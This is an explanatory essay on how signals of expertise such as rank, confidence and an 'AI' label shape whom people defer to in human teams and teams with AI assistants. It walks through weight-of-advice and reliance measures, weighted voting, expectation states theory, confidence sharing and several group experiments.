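# How Signals of Expertise Shape Whom People Defer To in Human Teams and in Teams with AI

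## What deference is and how it is measured

Deference means adopting another's answer because of who or what gave it, rather than because one has checked the reasons. Most group decisions involve some deference, since members seldom have the time or knowledge to check everything the others say. Since at least the 1950s, social psychologists have studied how people yield to one another's judgement. Researchers who study how people use computers have since borrowed their methods to study advice from AI.

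Suppose three colleagues at an engineering firm have until noon to bid for the repair of a pumping station and must estimate how many hours it will take. The newest colleague estimates 100. The head of the department, who has thirty years of experience in the trade, estimates 140. The third, who talks fast and never hedges, is sure it will take no more than 80. They also ask an AI assistant, which estimates 160 and gives a page of orderly reasoning. Nobody can check these estimates before noon because the actual hours will be known only when the work is done. The newest colleague is the only one who has repaired this make of pump, but nobody has thought to ask her about it.

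The group can judge competence by rank, manner, fluent prose and the label "AI". Each is an expertise signal, meaning anything observable that people take as a sign of competence, whether or not it predicts accuracy. Expertise itself is the ability to answer a certain kind of question correctly, and a person can have it without showing any sign of it. Bang and Frith (2017), in *Making better decisions in groups*, include rank, seniority, experience and expressed confidence among the signs people use to judge a colleague's reliability. Confidence can mislead even when it is sincere, as a crime victim may believe she remembers a face but pick an innocent person out of an identity parade. In this research, a status characteristic is a social attribute, such as rank or gender, from which people infer competence, and the confidence heuristic is the rule of thumb that the more confident speaker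 probably knows more.

Some signals have a closer tie to accuracy than others. A track record on the same kind of task is a count of right and wrong answers, whereas a page of reasoning is only text. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, bring out the difference with a washing machine that keeps underestimating when its cycle will end. The owner learns within a few washes how far to believe the display. A chatbot's answers seldom meet so prompt a check, and step-by-step reasoning on the screen can lead users to credit the system with more competence than it has demonstrated. On their account a human-sounding style only makes deference to a machine conceivable. What tips people into deferring is the belief that the machine is more capable than they are. (Plenty of humans can reason, after all, and one would not ask most of them to work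 out the dose of a drug.)

Suppose the newest colleague reads the assistant's answer and raises her own estimate from 100 to 118 hours. The assistant has had influence, which is how far one member's view moves another member's answer or the group's decision. If she read the reasoning, saw that she had forgotten the time it takes to drain the station, and added 18 hours for it, that is persuasion, a change of belief through a message such as an argument or explanation. If she skipped the reasoning and changed her estimate because the assistant "is usually good at this sort of thing", that is deference. Her new estimate is the same in both cases, and in practice persuasion and deference often mix.

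Reliance is acting on advice, for instance by submitting the bid with the assistant's figure. It differs from trust, which *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. People may have to use a system they do not much trust, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, so a questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for a record of what people did.

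People also give way for reasons that have little to do with who is right. In 1955, Deutsch and Gerard's *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* distinguished two kinds of influence. Under informational influence, people take another's view as evidence about reality. Under normative influence, they go along to meet others' expectations, and so win approval or avoid disapproval. The two usually occur together, but a person can say something she does not believe, or accept an opponent's view as evidence without wanting to agree.

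Their experiment shows how one might separate the two. Participants matched the length of a line with one of three others after learning that everyone else had given the same, plainly wrong, answer. Some answered aloud and face to face, while others pressed a button behind a partition. The wrong answers were the same in both settings, so if people conform more face to face, the likely cause is the audience. The separation was imperfect, because many of those behind partitions did not realise they were anonymous. Normative influence is stronger in public and where the relationship will continue, according to the summary in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026). Someone alone with an AI assistant may have little reason to fear its disapproval, but she may well worry what her colleagues will think if she ignores a tool the firm has paid for.

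### The judge-adviser experiment

The commonest way to measure the influence of advice has three steps. One person, the judge, estimates a quantity such as the distance between two cities. The judge then sees an adviser's estimate, and finally gives a second answer, which may or may not differ from the first. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, give the standard formula for the result:

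weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

The colleague who started at 100 hours, saw advice of 160 and ended at 118 moved 18 of a possible 60 hours, so her weight of advice is 18/60 = 0.30. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it fully.

The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is then zero. Some judges overshoot the advice and score above 1, and researchers commonly reduce those scores to 1. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* follows that practice and also computes the weight from absolute differences, which hides whether a judge moved toward the advice or away from it. A judge who moved away from the advice, from 100 to 82, would score 0.30, the same as the judge who went to 118. With signed differences, she would score −0.30.

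Researchers also cannot tell from a weight of 0.30 why the judge moved. To measure deference, they give every judge the same advice and change only the description of the adviser. Some judges read that the 160 comes from an expert, others that it comes from a novice or a fellow participant. The advice comes without reasons, so judges have no argument to check. If the judges were randomly assigned to the descriptions, a reliable difference between the groups' average weights must come from the description.

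Giving advice a high weight does not always make the judge more accurate. If the pumping station really takes 130 hours, moving from 100 to 118 cuts her error from 30 hours to 12, but if it takes 90, the same move raises her error from 10 hours to 28. Averaging two honest, independent estimates usually improves accuracy because their errors partly cancel, so Bailey and colleagues treat a weight of 0.5 as a rational use of advice. That benchmark makes most sense when the judge and adviser are about equally accurate.

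The method is easy to apply to an AI adviser, which advises one person and leaves the decision to them. Baines, Dalal and colleagues (2024), in *Advice from artificial intelligence*, distinguish such systems from those that act on their own and those that work as members of a team. An AI teammate, which takes part in a group's discussion or vote, is harder to study with this design because several members influence one another at once.

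### Following advice that is right or wrong

Many decisions are yes or no, so researchers can't measure how far someone moves toward the advice. Instead, they count how often people switch to the adviser's answer. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines the level of reliance as the probability that the decision-maker chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from the human's. This is written Pr[a = y<sup>AI</sup> | y<sup>AI</sup> ≠ y<sup>H</sup>], where a is the final choice and y<sup>AI</sup> and y<sup>H</sup> are the AI's and the human's recommendations.

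The condition after the bar limits the measure to cases where the person's first answer differs from the advice. Suppose an inspector answers 100 yes-or-no questions, and an AI adviser's answers match her first answers on 80 of them. She switches to the AI's answer on five of the other 20, so her final answers agree with the AI's on 85 of the 100 questions. That looks like heavy reliance, but her reliance is only 0.25, because she switched in five of the 20 cases where they disagreed. To calculate this, experimenters need her first answer before the advice appears.

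When the first answer and the advice conflict and one of them is right, there are four possible outcomes. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes them roughly as follows.

| First answer | Advice | What the person does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Switches to the advice | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the first answer | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the first answer | Correct self-reliance |
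| Right | Wrong | Switches to the advice | Over-reliance |

Studies count over-reliance differently. Raees and Papangelis describe an older convention that counts any final answer matching wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the person had made the same mistake unaided. The newer convention excludes such cases because the advice did not change the answer.

Suppose the AI is right in 12 of the inspector's 20 disagreements with it and wrong in the other eight. If her five switches all fall among the 12, she ends with 13 right answers. If they all fall among the eight, she ends with three. Her reliance is 0.25 either way. The amount of deference is therefore a poor guide to whether it helped, which depends on whether people defer when the other party is right and not when it is wrong.

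There is still a serious argument for always deferring to a better source. If a source is right 90% of the time and you are right 60% of the time, you will be right 90% of the time if you always follow it, but only 75% of the time if you follow it on a random half of the questions. Some philosophers conclude that the word of a real authority should entirely replace one's own reasons. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, objects that even a superior source may not have considered everything the user knows. For example, an assistant's answer may not account for a road closure on the way to the pumping station. Lange recommends deferring by default to a system that is in a better position to know, but holding back when the question lies outside the domain in which the system has been validated, when the system shows bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable source disagrees,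 or when the user has evidence the system plausibly missed.

Accuracy then depends heavily on whether people can recognise the exceptions. Someone who overrules a better source on every hunch will be less accurate, and so will a group that gives its weakest and strongest members nearly the same say. The tendency to weight members' opinions more equally than their abilities warrant is called equality bias.

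An adviser's stated confidence could help people spot the exceptions if it tracks the adviser's accuracy. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the adviser is right. When well-calibrated advisers say they are 70% sure, they are right about 70% of the time. Suppose three advisers each answer 20 questions and get 14 right. Anna says "95% sure" every time, so she is overconfident by 25 percentage points. Ben says "70% sure" every time, so he is perfectly calibrated, but his confidence doesn't show which answers to doubt. Carla says "90% sure" on ten questions and gets nine right, and says "50% sure" on the other ten and gets five right. She is also calibrated, and her confidence helps separate her right answers from her wrong ones, which Bang and Frith call resolution.

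A listener might be right 60% of the time on her own, on easy and hard questions alike. With Ben, she does best to follow him on every question, and she scores 14. With Carla, she can accept Carla's ten confident answers and use her own judgement on the rest, for an expected score of 9 + 6 = 15. Anna is as accurate as the other two but sounds surest, so a listener who goes by confidence alone will pick her. When confidence is accurate and the judgements are independent, a group can also weight its members' votes by confidence, as Meyen, Sigg and colleagues (2021) explain in *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting*.

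### Demonstrable answers and hidden profiles

How much a group needs signals of expertise depends on the task. Following earlier work by Laughlin and Ellis, Levine and Smith (2013), in *Group Cognition*, give four conditions under which a group can demonstrate a correct answer: the members agree on a system for finding it, such as algebra; they have enough information to derive it; at least one of them knows the answer and is able and willing to show why it is right; and the others can recognise it when they see it. A group that meets all four has little need to defer, because any member can check the answer. The bid for the pumping station does not meet the second condition, because there is a true number of hours but not enough information to derive it by noon.

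Jury verdicts and questions of taste lie towards the other end of the scale, among matters of judgement. Some of these matters, such as moral questions, may have no single correct answer. In those cases, researchers can measure how much advice changed people's answers, but they cannot call the change over-reliance.

Stasser and Titus (1985) introduced the hidden-profile task in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* to study groups whose members each hold part of the answer. In a version from *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* (Fiedler, Hofferbert and Wöllert, 2018), three people must choose between two candidates. Candidate A is better, with six good points and three bad ones, while B has three good and six bad. All three people know A's bad points and B's good ones, but the experimenter divides A's good points and B's bad ones among them, two of each per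 person. Each member therefore sees two good and three bad points for A, and three good and two bad for B, and so favours B before the discussion starts.

Deferring to the cleverest member will not help here, because the facts that person has also favour B. The group's unanimity should not reassure it either, since the three opinions rest partly on the same six shared facts. Meyen and colleagues similarly note that radiologists' diagnoses are not fully independent when they all read the same X-ray. An AI assistant that had only the shared file would be in a worse position than any member, because it would see only three points against A and three in favour of B. The group can find the better candidate only by pooling the facts its members hold privately, which is easier if they know who knows what. Psychologists call this shared knowledge of who knows what transactive memory.

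Researchers study how signals of expertise turn into influence in several ways. Theories use stated assumptions to derive who ought to gain influence or who will. Laboratory experiments can test these theories by varying one signal at a time, though often with strangers and small stakes. Tests on language models use much the same method but record the behaviour of models, not people. Field experiments, workplace records and surveys come closer to real teams, but they seldom record what people privately answered before hearing from others. Without that first answer, it is hard to tell whether someone was influenced or already agreed.

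## Theories of who gets deferred to

A group that knew how often each member was right could calculate how much weight to give each opinion. Real groups rarely know this, so they go by rank, by how confident someone sounds, or by what they have picked up about who knows what. The calculation is still useful because it shows how much accuracy groups lose by relying on these cues.

### The best weights

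Suppose four engineers listen to a pump to judge whether a bearing is worn. Before they listen, the bearing is as likely to be worn as not. The most experienced engineer, who is right 80% of the time, says it is worn. The other three, who are each right 60% of the time, say it is not. Their errors are independent.

If the bearing is worn, the experienced engineer is right and the other three are wrong, and the chance of these answers is 0.8 × 0.4³ = 0.0512. If the bearing is sound, the chance of the same answers is 0.2 × 0.6³ = 0.0432. The answers fit a worn bearing slightly better, so the group should side with the experienced engineer, who will be right in about 54% of such cases.

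In general, each member's answer multiplies the odds in its favour by p/(1 − p), where p is how often that member is right. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the group can give each member a weight of

w = ln(p/(1 − p))

and choose the answer with the larger total. The experienced engineer has a weight of ln 4 = 1.39. Each of the others has ln 1.5 = 0.41, so three of them have 1.22 between them and lose. A fourth who agreed with them would bring their total to 1.62, and they would win. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit the rule to Nitzan and Paroush, who showed in 1982 that no other way of combining such answers errs less often.

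The weights rise steeply as accuracy approaches 100%. A member who is right 99% of the time has a weight of 4.60, enough to outweigh eleven members who are right 60% of the time. A member who is right half the time does no better than guessing and has a weight of zero. Someone who is right less than half the time has a negative weight, so the group should treat her yes as evidence for no.

Equality bias can make a group less accurate than its best member. If one member is right 80% of the time and the other four are right 60% of the time, a plain majority vote is right about 75% of the time. Weighting each member's vote by the log-odds of being right raises this to 80.5%. Nearly all of the gain comes from letting the best member decide, since the other four overrule her only when they all disagree with her.

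The group has to estimate p, though, and short track records mislead. Over ten questions, a member with 60% accuracy will do at least as well as one with 80% accuracy about 22% of the time. A member who has answered three questions, all correctly, has an estimated p of 1 and so an infinite weight. For short records, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a more cautious weight, the estimated p minus one half. This weight is always finite, but it gives too little influence to an outstanding member. Five members with 60% accuracy, weighted 0.10 each, would outvote one with 99% accuracy, whose weight is only 0.49.

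When people have no record of others' results, they may judge competence by agreement. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) models judges who estimate an expert's competence by how often they expect to agree with that expert. A judge with 60% accuracy will agree with an independent expert with 80% accuracy on 56% of questions (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2). She will agree with a colleague with 60% accuracy on 52%, so the expert hardly stands out. A judge with 90% accuracy would agree with them on 74% and 58% of questions, so she could tell them apart much sooner. The method therefore works worst for the least accurate judges, who most need an expert.

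### When errors go together

Berend and Kontorovich call independence the only truly restrictive assumption behind the log-odds rule. The three engineers at 60% had a combined weight of 1.22 because each brought separate evidence. If all three had repeated the same maintenance report, the group would have had one piece of evidence with a weight of 0.41, and more people repeating it would not have increased that weight.

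The advantage of independent votes over copying one source grows with the size of the group. Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, holds that a majority of independent voters who are each somewhat better than chance becomes almost certain to be right as their number grows. If 101 independent voters are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but if they all copy one source with the same accuracy, the majority is right only 60% of the time.

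Most real groups fall between these extremes. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) takes a standard model in which an outside opinion leader sways voters and translates it into ordinary measures of correlation. In a simple version, each voter copies the leader with probability c and otherwise judges alone, and the leader and voters are all equally accurate. The correlation between any two votes is then c², so if voters copy the leader half the time, their votes correlate at 0.25.

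Ladha showed in 1992 that strong positive correlation between votes can keep a majority's accuracy from ever approaching certainty. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) reviews his work, which also covers groups where members of different camps tend to make opposite mistakes. Those errors cancel, and a majority can then be more accurate than it would be if members voted independently. Pairwise correlations alone do not determine a group's accuracy, because different patterns of dependence can produce the same correlations but very different levels of majority accuracy.

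### Status and expectations

In a 1954 study of bomber crews, Torrance found that pilots influenced the crew's decisions more than navigators did, and navigators more than gunners. This held even when the pilot was wrong, and even when the task was to make up a story about an ambiguous picture, which has little to do with flying. Berger, Cohen and Zelditch (1971), in *Status Characteristics and Social Interaction*, gathered this and similar findings from juries and hospital wards and built a theory to explain them. This theory became the core of expectation states theory, a sociological research programme on how beliefs about competence organise small groups.

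The theory applies when members want the right answer to a shared task and think it proper to use one another's opinions. A jury qualifies, and friends at a party usually do not. It describes a chain of steps:

1. Members notice a characteristic on which they differ and to whose forms they attach different worth, such as military rank.
2. They associate the higher rank with competence in general.
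3. Unless they already believe that rank has nothing to do with the task, they treat it as relevant.
4. They expect better work from the person of higher rank, and act accordingly.

Berger and colleagues call the third step the burden of proof, because people treat status as relevant to a task until they have a reason not to. Most people think academic rank and athletic ability are unrelated, so they don't defer to a professor's rank on a basketball court. They have no such belief about an unfamiliar task, so status still affects whom they defer to.

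In the fourth step, members yield to the higher-status person in disagreements, and they also ask for that person's opinion more often, hear more of that person's suggestions and judge those suggestions more favorably. A person whom nobody asks has little chance to correct the group's view of her. The newest colleague in the pumping-station example is in this position, though she is the only one who has repaired that make of pump. In *Expectation States Theory*, Correll and Ridgeway describe the same loop across a society, where beliefs about women's competence make women less likely to emerge as leaders, which helps sustain those beliefs.

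People usually have several signs of status. In the theory's later, mathematical form, two signs that point the same way, with strengths a and b, have a combined strength of a + b − ab. Two signs of strength 0.3 therefore give 0.51 rather than 0.6, and each further sign of the same strength adds less than the one before. Members combine the favourable and unfavourable signs separately, then subtract the unfavourable total from the favourable one to form their expectation for that person.

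### The experiment with staged disagreements

Berger and colleagues tested the theory with an experiment that reduces a group to two people and one apparent difference in status. The participants actually have the same status and never see each other. The experimenter tells each of them that their partner has higher or lower status, for example by telling a staff sergeant that the partner is a captain.

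Participants then decide whether each of a series of large rectangles, made up of small black and white ones, contains more black or more white. The experimenter calls the necessary skill "contrast sensitivity" and tells them it is unrelated to mathematical or artistic ability. The two areas are so nearly equal that people choose white about half the time. On each trial, a participant makes a first choice, sees what is supposedly the partner's choice, and makes a final choice. The experimenter controls the signals between them and can make the partner appear to disagree on any trial. The outcome measure is the share of disagreements in which the participant stays with the first choice.

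As in the judge-adviser experiment, the advice comes without reasons, and here the picture also gives people almost nothing to check the advice against. Some normative influence may remain, although in *Testing the spread of status value theory* (Walker, Webster and Bianchi, 2011) the partner never saw the final choice.

Researchers summarise the results with a straight line:

P(stay) = m + q(e<sub>self</sub> − e<sub>other</sub>)

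Here e<sub>self</sub> and e<sub>other</sub> are the expectations a participant holds for herself and for her partner. m is how often people in that setting keep their answers when they see no difference in competence, and q is how strongly a difference in expectations changes that rate. In the experiment by Walker and colleagues, m was 0.63 and q was 0.20. An advantage of about 0.37 in expectations predicts that a participant keeps her answer in 71% of disagreements. An equal disadvantage predicts 56%, so even people who believe their partner is superior keep their own answer more often than not. Over the 23 disagreements staged in the experiment, the difference between the two predictions is about three answers.

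In an early test, Moore told 45 junior-college students that their partner came from a high school and another 40 that their partner came from Stanford. Those who thought they had more education than their partner stuck with their own answers more often. Moore also told about half of each group that students from the better school did better at the task. This made no significant difference, as the burden-of-proof idea predicts, but with only about 20 people in each condition, he could easily have missed a moderate one.

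Berger and colleagues then tested 180 Air Force staff sergeants. They told each sergeant that the partner was either a captain or an airman third class, from a distant unit so that neither could give the other orders. According to the abstract of the 1972 journal article, also called *Status Characteristics and Social Interaction*, sergeants who believed their partner was an officer formed low expectations of themselves, and those who believed their partner was an airman formed high ones. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) repeated the design with language models instead of people.

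Walker and colleagues found that even a label with little meaning can affect who defers. They sorted 101 young women into types called "S2" and "Q2", supposedly from their taste in paintings. They then told the women either that S2 people had done well on a puzzle about surviving on the moon or that S2 people tended to have better jobs and higher salaries. Women labeled S2 stayed with their own answers in 73% of disagreements under the first story and 68% under the second, compared with 56% for women labeled Q2 under either story. The equation fits these figures closely, but the researchers estimated m and q from the same four percentages, so the close fit is weaker evidence than it appears.

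The size of the effect also depends on the setting. Thye and Kalkhoff (2009), in *Seeing the Forest Through the Trees*, collected 28 such experiments, in which m ranged from 0.50 to 0.79 and q from about 0.01 to 0.22. The sergeants had the highest m. In one computerised version of the experiment, m was 0.13 lower and q 0.05 lower than in the original, so people yielded more readily overall and status mattered less. Studies that discarded more participants, such as those who doubted the story about the partner, also had a lower m, so some of the readiness to yield may come from excluding people who would not have yielded.

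### When confidence is honest

Once discussion starts, members also hear how sure each speaker sounds, and can defer to whoever sounds most confident, a rule known as the confidence heuristic. *Does interaction matter?* cites evidence that a computer that always picks the more confident of two people's separate answers can be more accurate than either person. The heuristic works only if people are more confident when they are right and show it.

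People have good reason to present their expertise honestly when they share the listener's goal. If two colleagues gain only when their joint answer is correct, neither benefits from exaggerating, because it would make a wrong answer more likely. A speaker who wants to get her way whether or not she is right does have a reason to exaggerate. Economists call a claim cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener cannot check it.

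A little arithmetic shows what could keep such a speaker honest. Say that getting her way is worth 1 to her, and that the group follows her only if she sounds sure. When she knows the subject she is right 95% of the time, and when she is guessing she is right 55% of the time. If she sounds sure and proves wrong, she loses C in reputation, after allowing for the chance that nobody notices. Sounding sure then costs her 0.05C on average when she knows and 0.45C when she is guessing. She will sound sure only when she knows if

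0.05C < 1 < 0.45C,

so C must lie between about 2.2 and 20. With a smaller penalty she always sounds sure, and her confidence carries no information. With a larger one she hedges even when she knows. The colleague who insisted that the pumping station would take no more than 80 hours probably faces a small C. By the time the work is done, few people will remember who said what.

Even sincere speakers are hard to compare. According to *Interpersonal alignment of neural evidence accumulation to social exchange of confidence*, the same expression of confidence can stand for very different degrees of uncertainty in different people. People also have poor access to how they reached a decision. *The role of metacognition in human social interactions* (Frith, 2012) describes an experiment in which people chose between two jams, then explained their choice while tasting it again. Sometimes the experimenters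 secretly gave them the jam they had rejected. In more than half of these cases, people did not notice the switch and explained why they had chosen that jam.

Partners who express confidence on different scales may resolve the difference by drifting towards the same level of confidence. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* describes this matching as a way of negotiating influence. Matching suits partners of equal ability, but when abilities differ, it removes the difference in confidence that a listener would need to tell who is more able.

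### Weighted confidence sharing

In 2010 Bahrami and colleagues proposed a model of how two people combine their confidence, and tested it with a simple visual task. According to *Joint perceptual decision-making*, two people sat at separate screens in a dark room and saw two displays of six striped patches, each lasting 85 milliseconds. In one display, one patch had a stronger contrast than the rest. Each person privately chose whether it was in the first or the second display. If they agreed, they went on to the next trial; otherwise they talked for as long as they liked and gave a joint answer.

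The researchers varied how much the odd patch stood out and plotted each person's answers against it. A person with sharp perception goes quickly from guessing to near certainty as the patch stands out more. The steepness of the resulting curve is the person's sensitivity, s, which is higher when their perception is less noisy. They measured the pair's sensitivity in the same way from the joint answers.

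In the model, confidence is the size of the difference a person perceives, divided by the noise in that person's perception. Each person's confidence then has a random error of the same size, say 1, and a real difference d produces an average confidence of d × s. If the partners simply add their signed confidences, the average is d(s₁ + s₂). The combined error is √2, because independent errors add by their squares. The pair's sensitivity is therefore

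s<sub>pair</sub> = (s₁ + s₂)/√2.

The best method multiplies each person's confidence by that person's sensitivity before adding. By the same arithmetic, the pair's sensitivity is then √(s₁² + s₂²). But the partners would need to know how reliable each of them is, and they cannot learn this from a single expression of confidence. The table shows how much the pair loses without this knowledge when the better partner has a sensitivity of 1.

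| Weaker partner's sensitivity | Best possible pair | Pair that adds confidences |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0.70 | 1.22 | 1.20 |
| 0.41 | 1.08 | 1.00 |
| 0.30 | 1.04 | 0.92 |

Equally sensitive partners do as well together as they would with ideal weights. When the weaker partner's sensitivity is √2 − 1, or about 0.41, times the stronger partner's, the pair only matches its better member, and below that ratio it does worse. With ideal weights, even a weak partner would help a little.

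In the founding experiment, pairs were more accurate than their better member when both people had similar sensitivity, but not when one was much less sensitive. The model predicts this failure, while the ideal rule does not. But Bahrami and colleagues had made some people less sensitive by adding visual noise to one of the two screens at random from trial to trial, so nobody could learn whom to discount.

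In a later experiment, reported in *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2012) removed that possible explanation by giving the noise to the same person throughout and telling both partners after every trial who had been right. The 15 pairs who talked still did worse than their better member. Another 15 pairs could not talk and instead showed their confidence by moving a marker up to five steps along a line. They did about as well as their better member, although the model predicted a loss for them too. The loss therefore depends partly on how people communicate, and the model does little to explain why. *The Perceptual and Social Components of Metacognition* notes that the model gives no clues about the psychological mechanisms behind a pair's confidence in its joint decision.

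### Learning who knows what

Over time, a team can learn the multiplier missing from a pair's sum of confidences. In the 1980s, the psychologist Daniel Wegner introduced the concept of transactive memory to explain how couples and teams remember more than any one member could. For example, if one partner remembers birthdays and the other remembers tax deadlines, each needs to remember only whom to ask about the rest.

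In a team with a good transactive memory, members learn who is good at what and revise that picture as they work together. They pass new information to whoever looks after the subject, so a letter about pump seals goes to the person who handles pumps. When a question comes up, they ask that person first. This saves effort because people can specialise, but it makes each of them depend on a picture of their teammates' expertise that may be wrong.

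A directory of who knows what lets a team weight each person differently by topic, instead of giving each person a single weight. An engineer may be right 80% of the time about pumps (a weight of 1.39) and 55% of the time about budgets (0.20). A team that knows this can defer to her on pumps and question her on budgets. The team can also use the directory in a hidden-profile task, where the best person to ask is whoever holds a missing fact, even if that person prefers the wrong option.

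A team needs time to learn who knows what. If one member answers 60% of questions correctly and another answers 80%, the weaker member will match or outscore the stronger one about 22% of the time after ten questions, and about 2% of the time after 50. Many teams never see 50 clear results on the same kind of question, and the results they do see may arrive months late. Bahrami and colleagues suggest that teams can use shared confidence when outcomes are unavailable. Teams can also use job titles, so a new team's first judgments of who knows what may simply copy its status order.

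### When the confident voice is a machine

Under the log-odds rule, an assistant's weight depends on how often it is right about the kind of question at hand and on whether its errors are independent of everyone else's, not on its fluency. Suppose an assistant is right 80% of the time, and three colleagues each consult it before a meeting and repeat its answer. Counting the assistant, the same answer is then given four times. It still has only an 80% chance of being right because it comes from one source, whereas agreement among four independent sources, each right 80% of the time, would raise that chance to 99.6%.

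Consulting several AI assistants may not help much, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o with a Claude and a Gemini model on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, though some of the questions may have been in their training data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models often gave the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models had more correlated errors. If that pattern persists, assistants will become less useful for checking one another as they improve.

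Expectation states theory predicts that labelling a teammate "AI" will affect how much people defer to it. If people associate "AI" with general competence, the burden of proof will carry that belief into tasks on which nobody has tested the system, much as the S2 label carried success at a moon puzzle into judgements about black and white rectangles. If people think machines are clumsy or ignorant, the same process should make them keep their own answers more often. People may also resist an AI teammate's influence whatever its reputation, because a team may well regard it as an outsider. *Group Membership and Social Influence* (Barnum and Markovsky, 2007) found that members of a participant's own group had more influence than outsiders. However, the theory was developed for people and does not settle whether a machine counts as a group member at all.

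The signalling argument gives less reason to trust a confident machine than a confident colleague. A language model can produce an assured paragraph as easily as a hesitant one, and it has no reputation on the team to lose. Its confidence can still be informative if its developers have trained it to match its wording to its accuracy, since that training can serve the same function as the penalty C. Listeners usually cannot tell whether a model has been trained this way, and those who apply the habits they learned with people will follow the assured paragraph regardless.

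Weighted confidence sharing implies that a person and an AI assistant can perform worse together than the assistant would alone, if the assistant is the stronger partner. For example, if the person has a sensitivity of 1 and the assistant has a sensitivity of 3, combining their confidences as equals gives the pair a sensitivity of 2.83, while ideal weights would give 3.16. The collaboration therefore looks like a success when compared with the person alone, but a slight failure when compared with the assistant alone.

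In transactive memory theory, a general-purpose assistant makes it harder for a team to learn who knows what, because it answers everything. Human specialists help colleagues learn this by turning questions away ("ask Maria, she does the budgets"), whereas an assistant may write just as smoothly about subjects on which it is unreliable. The theory predicts that teams will at first defer to the assistant on too many subjects, and will get better at using it only on subjects where they see results. A software update can then change what the assistant is good at without changing how it sounds, leaving the team to rely on an outdated sense of its strengths.

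## Experiments on groups of people

Experimenters know the correct answers and can control who has good information, so they can check whether the members who sway a group are the ones who are right. Their results seem to conflict. In some experiments the better-informed person wins almost every disagreement, while in others people give nearly equal weight to the opinions of skilled and unskilled partners.

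### Pairs in which one partner knows more

Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, ran three experiments to test both parts of the confidence heuristic, that better-informed people are more confident and that their partners follow them. In the first, 56 students worked in pairs to pick a suspect from nine photographs. Each partner had a composite picture of the culprit, supposedly from a different eyewitness. One composite closely resembled one of the photographs and the other resembled none. A low partition hid the composites, but the partners could talk for up to two minutes before each marked an answer. They earned 40p each if both picked the culprit, 20p each if both picked the same innocent person, and nothing if they picked different people. Each partner had the good composite on eight trials and the poor one on eight, so the effect of good evidence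 could not come from one partner being more forceful.

The partner with the good composite prevailed in 61% of trials and the other partner in 32%. They disagreed in the remaining 7%. To measure how much talking changed people's answers, the researchers compared the answers with those of 32 people who had worked alone in a pilot study. People with a poor composite picked the culprit 7% of the time when alone and 60% of the time after talking to a better-informed partner. Worse-informed partners also misled some people, since those with a good composite were right 73% of the time alone and 66% of the time after talking.

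The pairs could discuss many details of the faces, such as earrings and eyebrows, so the second experiment used plain shapes. Another 82 people judged which of two shapes was closer in size to a target. One partner saw a target that nearly matched one of the shapes, while the other saw a target midway between them in size. The better-informed partner prevailed in 86% of trials and the other in 8%.

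These figures overstate the influence, because two people choosing between two shapes will often agree by chance. In the pilot study, people with good evidence chose the right shape 90.5% of the time and people with poor evidence 53% of the time. If partners had ignored each other, they would both have been right in about 48% of trials, both been wrong in about 4%, and disagreed in the other 48%. They actually disagreed in only 6%. So partners settled most of their likely disagreements by talking, and they settled about eleven in twelve of those in favour of the better-informed partner.

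The third experiment suggests how partners knew whom to follow. About half of its 39 pairs talked face to face, and the rest typed messages from separate rooms. The better-informed partner prevailed in 85% of trials, with no detectable difference between the two settings, so tone of voice and facial expression were not essential. In many conversations, one person just proposed a shape and the other agreed. People with good evidence proposed an answer first on 73% of trials. People who proposed first more often also prevailed more often, both when their evidence was good (a correlation of 0.40) and when it was poor (0.43). Speaking first without proposing an answer made no significant difference.

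A quick answer is a signal of confidence, but people can also be quick by temperament. People who described themselves as more dominant prevailed more often when their evidence was poor, but dominance made no detectable difference when it was good.

Pulford and colleagues show convincingly that people with better evidence have more influence when partners share a goal. Their case that this influence comes from confidence is less direct, because they varied the evidence and asked about confidence only after the partners had talked. The payments also rewarded agreement on a wrong answer, so someone with no idea had a reason to accept any proposal.

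### Confidence among equally correct teammates

To separate the effects of confidence and competence, researchers need to compare people who are equally accurate but differ in confidence. *When Confidence and Competence Collide* (Fu, Lee and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2017) finds many such people in the records of nearly 12,600 team games played online. Players explore street-level photographs of an unknown place for three minutes, mark their guess on a world map and say how precise they think it is, from "Could be anywhere" to "I know the region!!!". The team then talks in a chat room and chooses a location with a single shared marker, which any member can move until all agree.

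The researchers measured each player's influence by how close the team's final marker was to that player's own guess. If the marker is 300 km from Ann's guess and 900 km from Ben's, Ann's influence relative to Ben's is 900/(900 + 300) = 0.75. A value of 0.5 means they had equal influence. The measure does not depend on who was right, so the researchers could compare it with correctness, which they scored on four levels from the wrong continent to the right region.

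More competent players had more influence on the team's answer. The further the best player was ahead of the worst, the closer the answer came to the best player's guess. But when the two players were at the same level of correctness, the more confident one still tended to have more influence (a rank correlation of 0.21). Fu and colleagues call this extra influence unjustified, which slightly overstates what their data show. A player who recognises French road signs scores the same as one who picks France on a hunch, but has better reasons to be confident. Some of the extra influence may therefore have gone to people who knew more.

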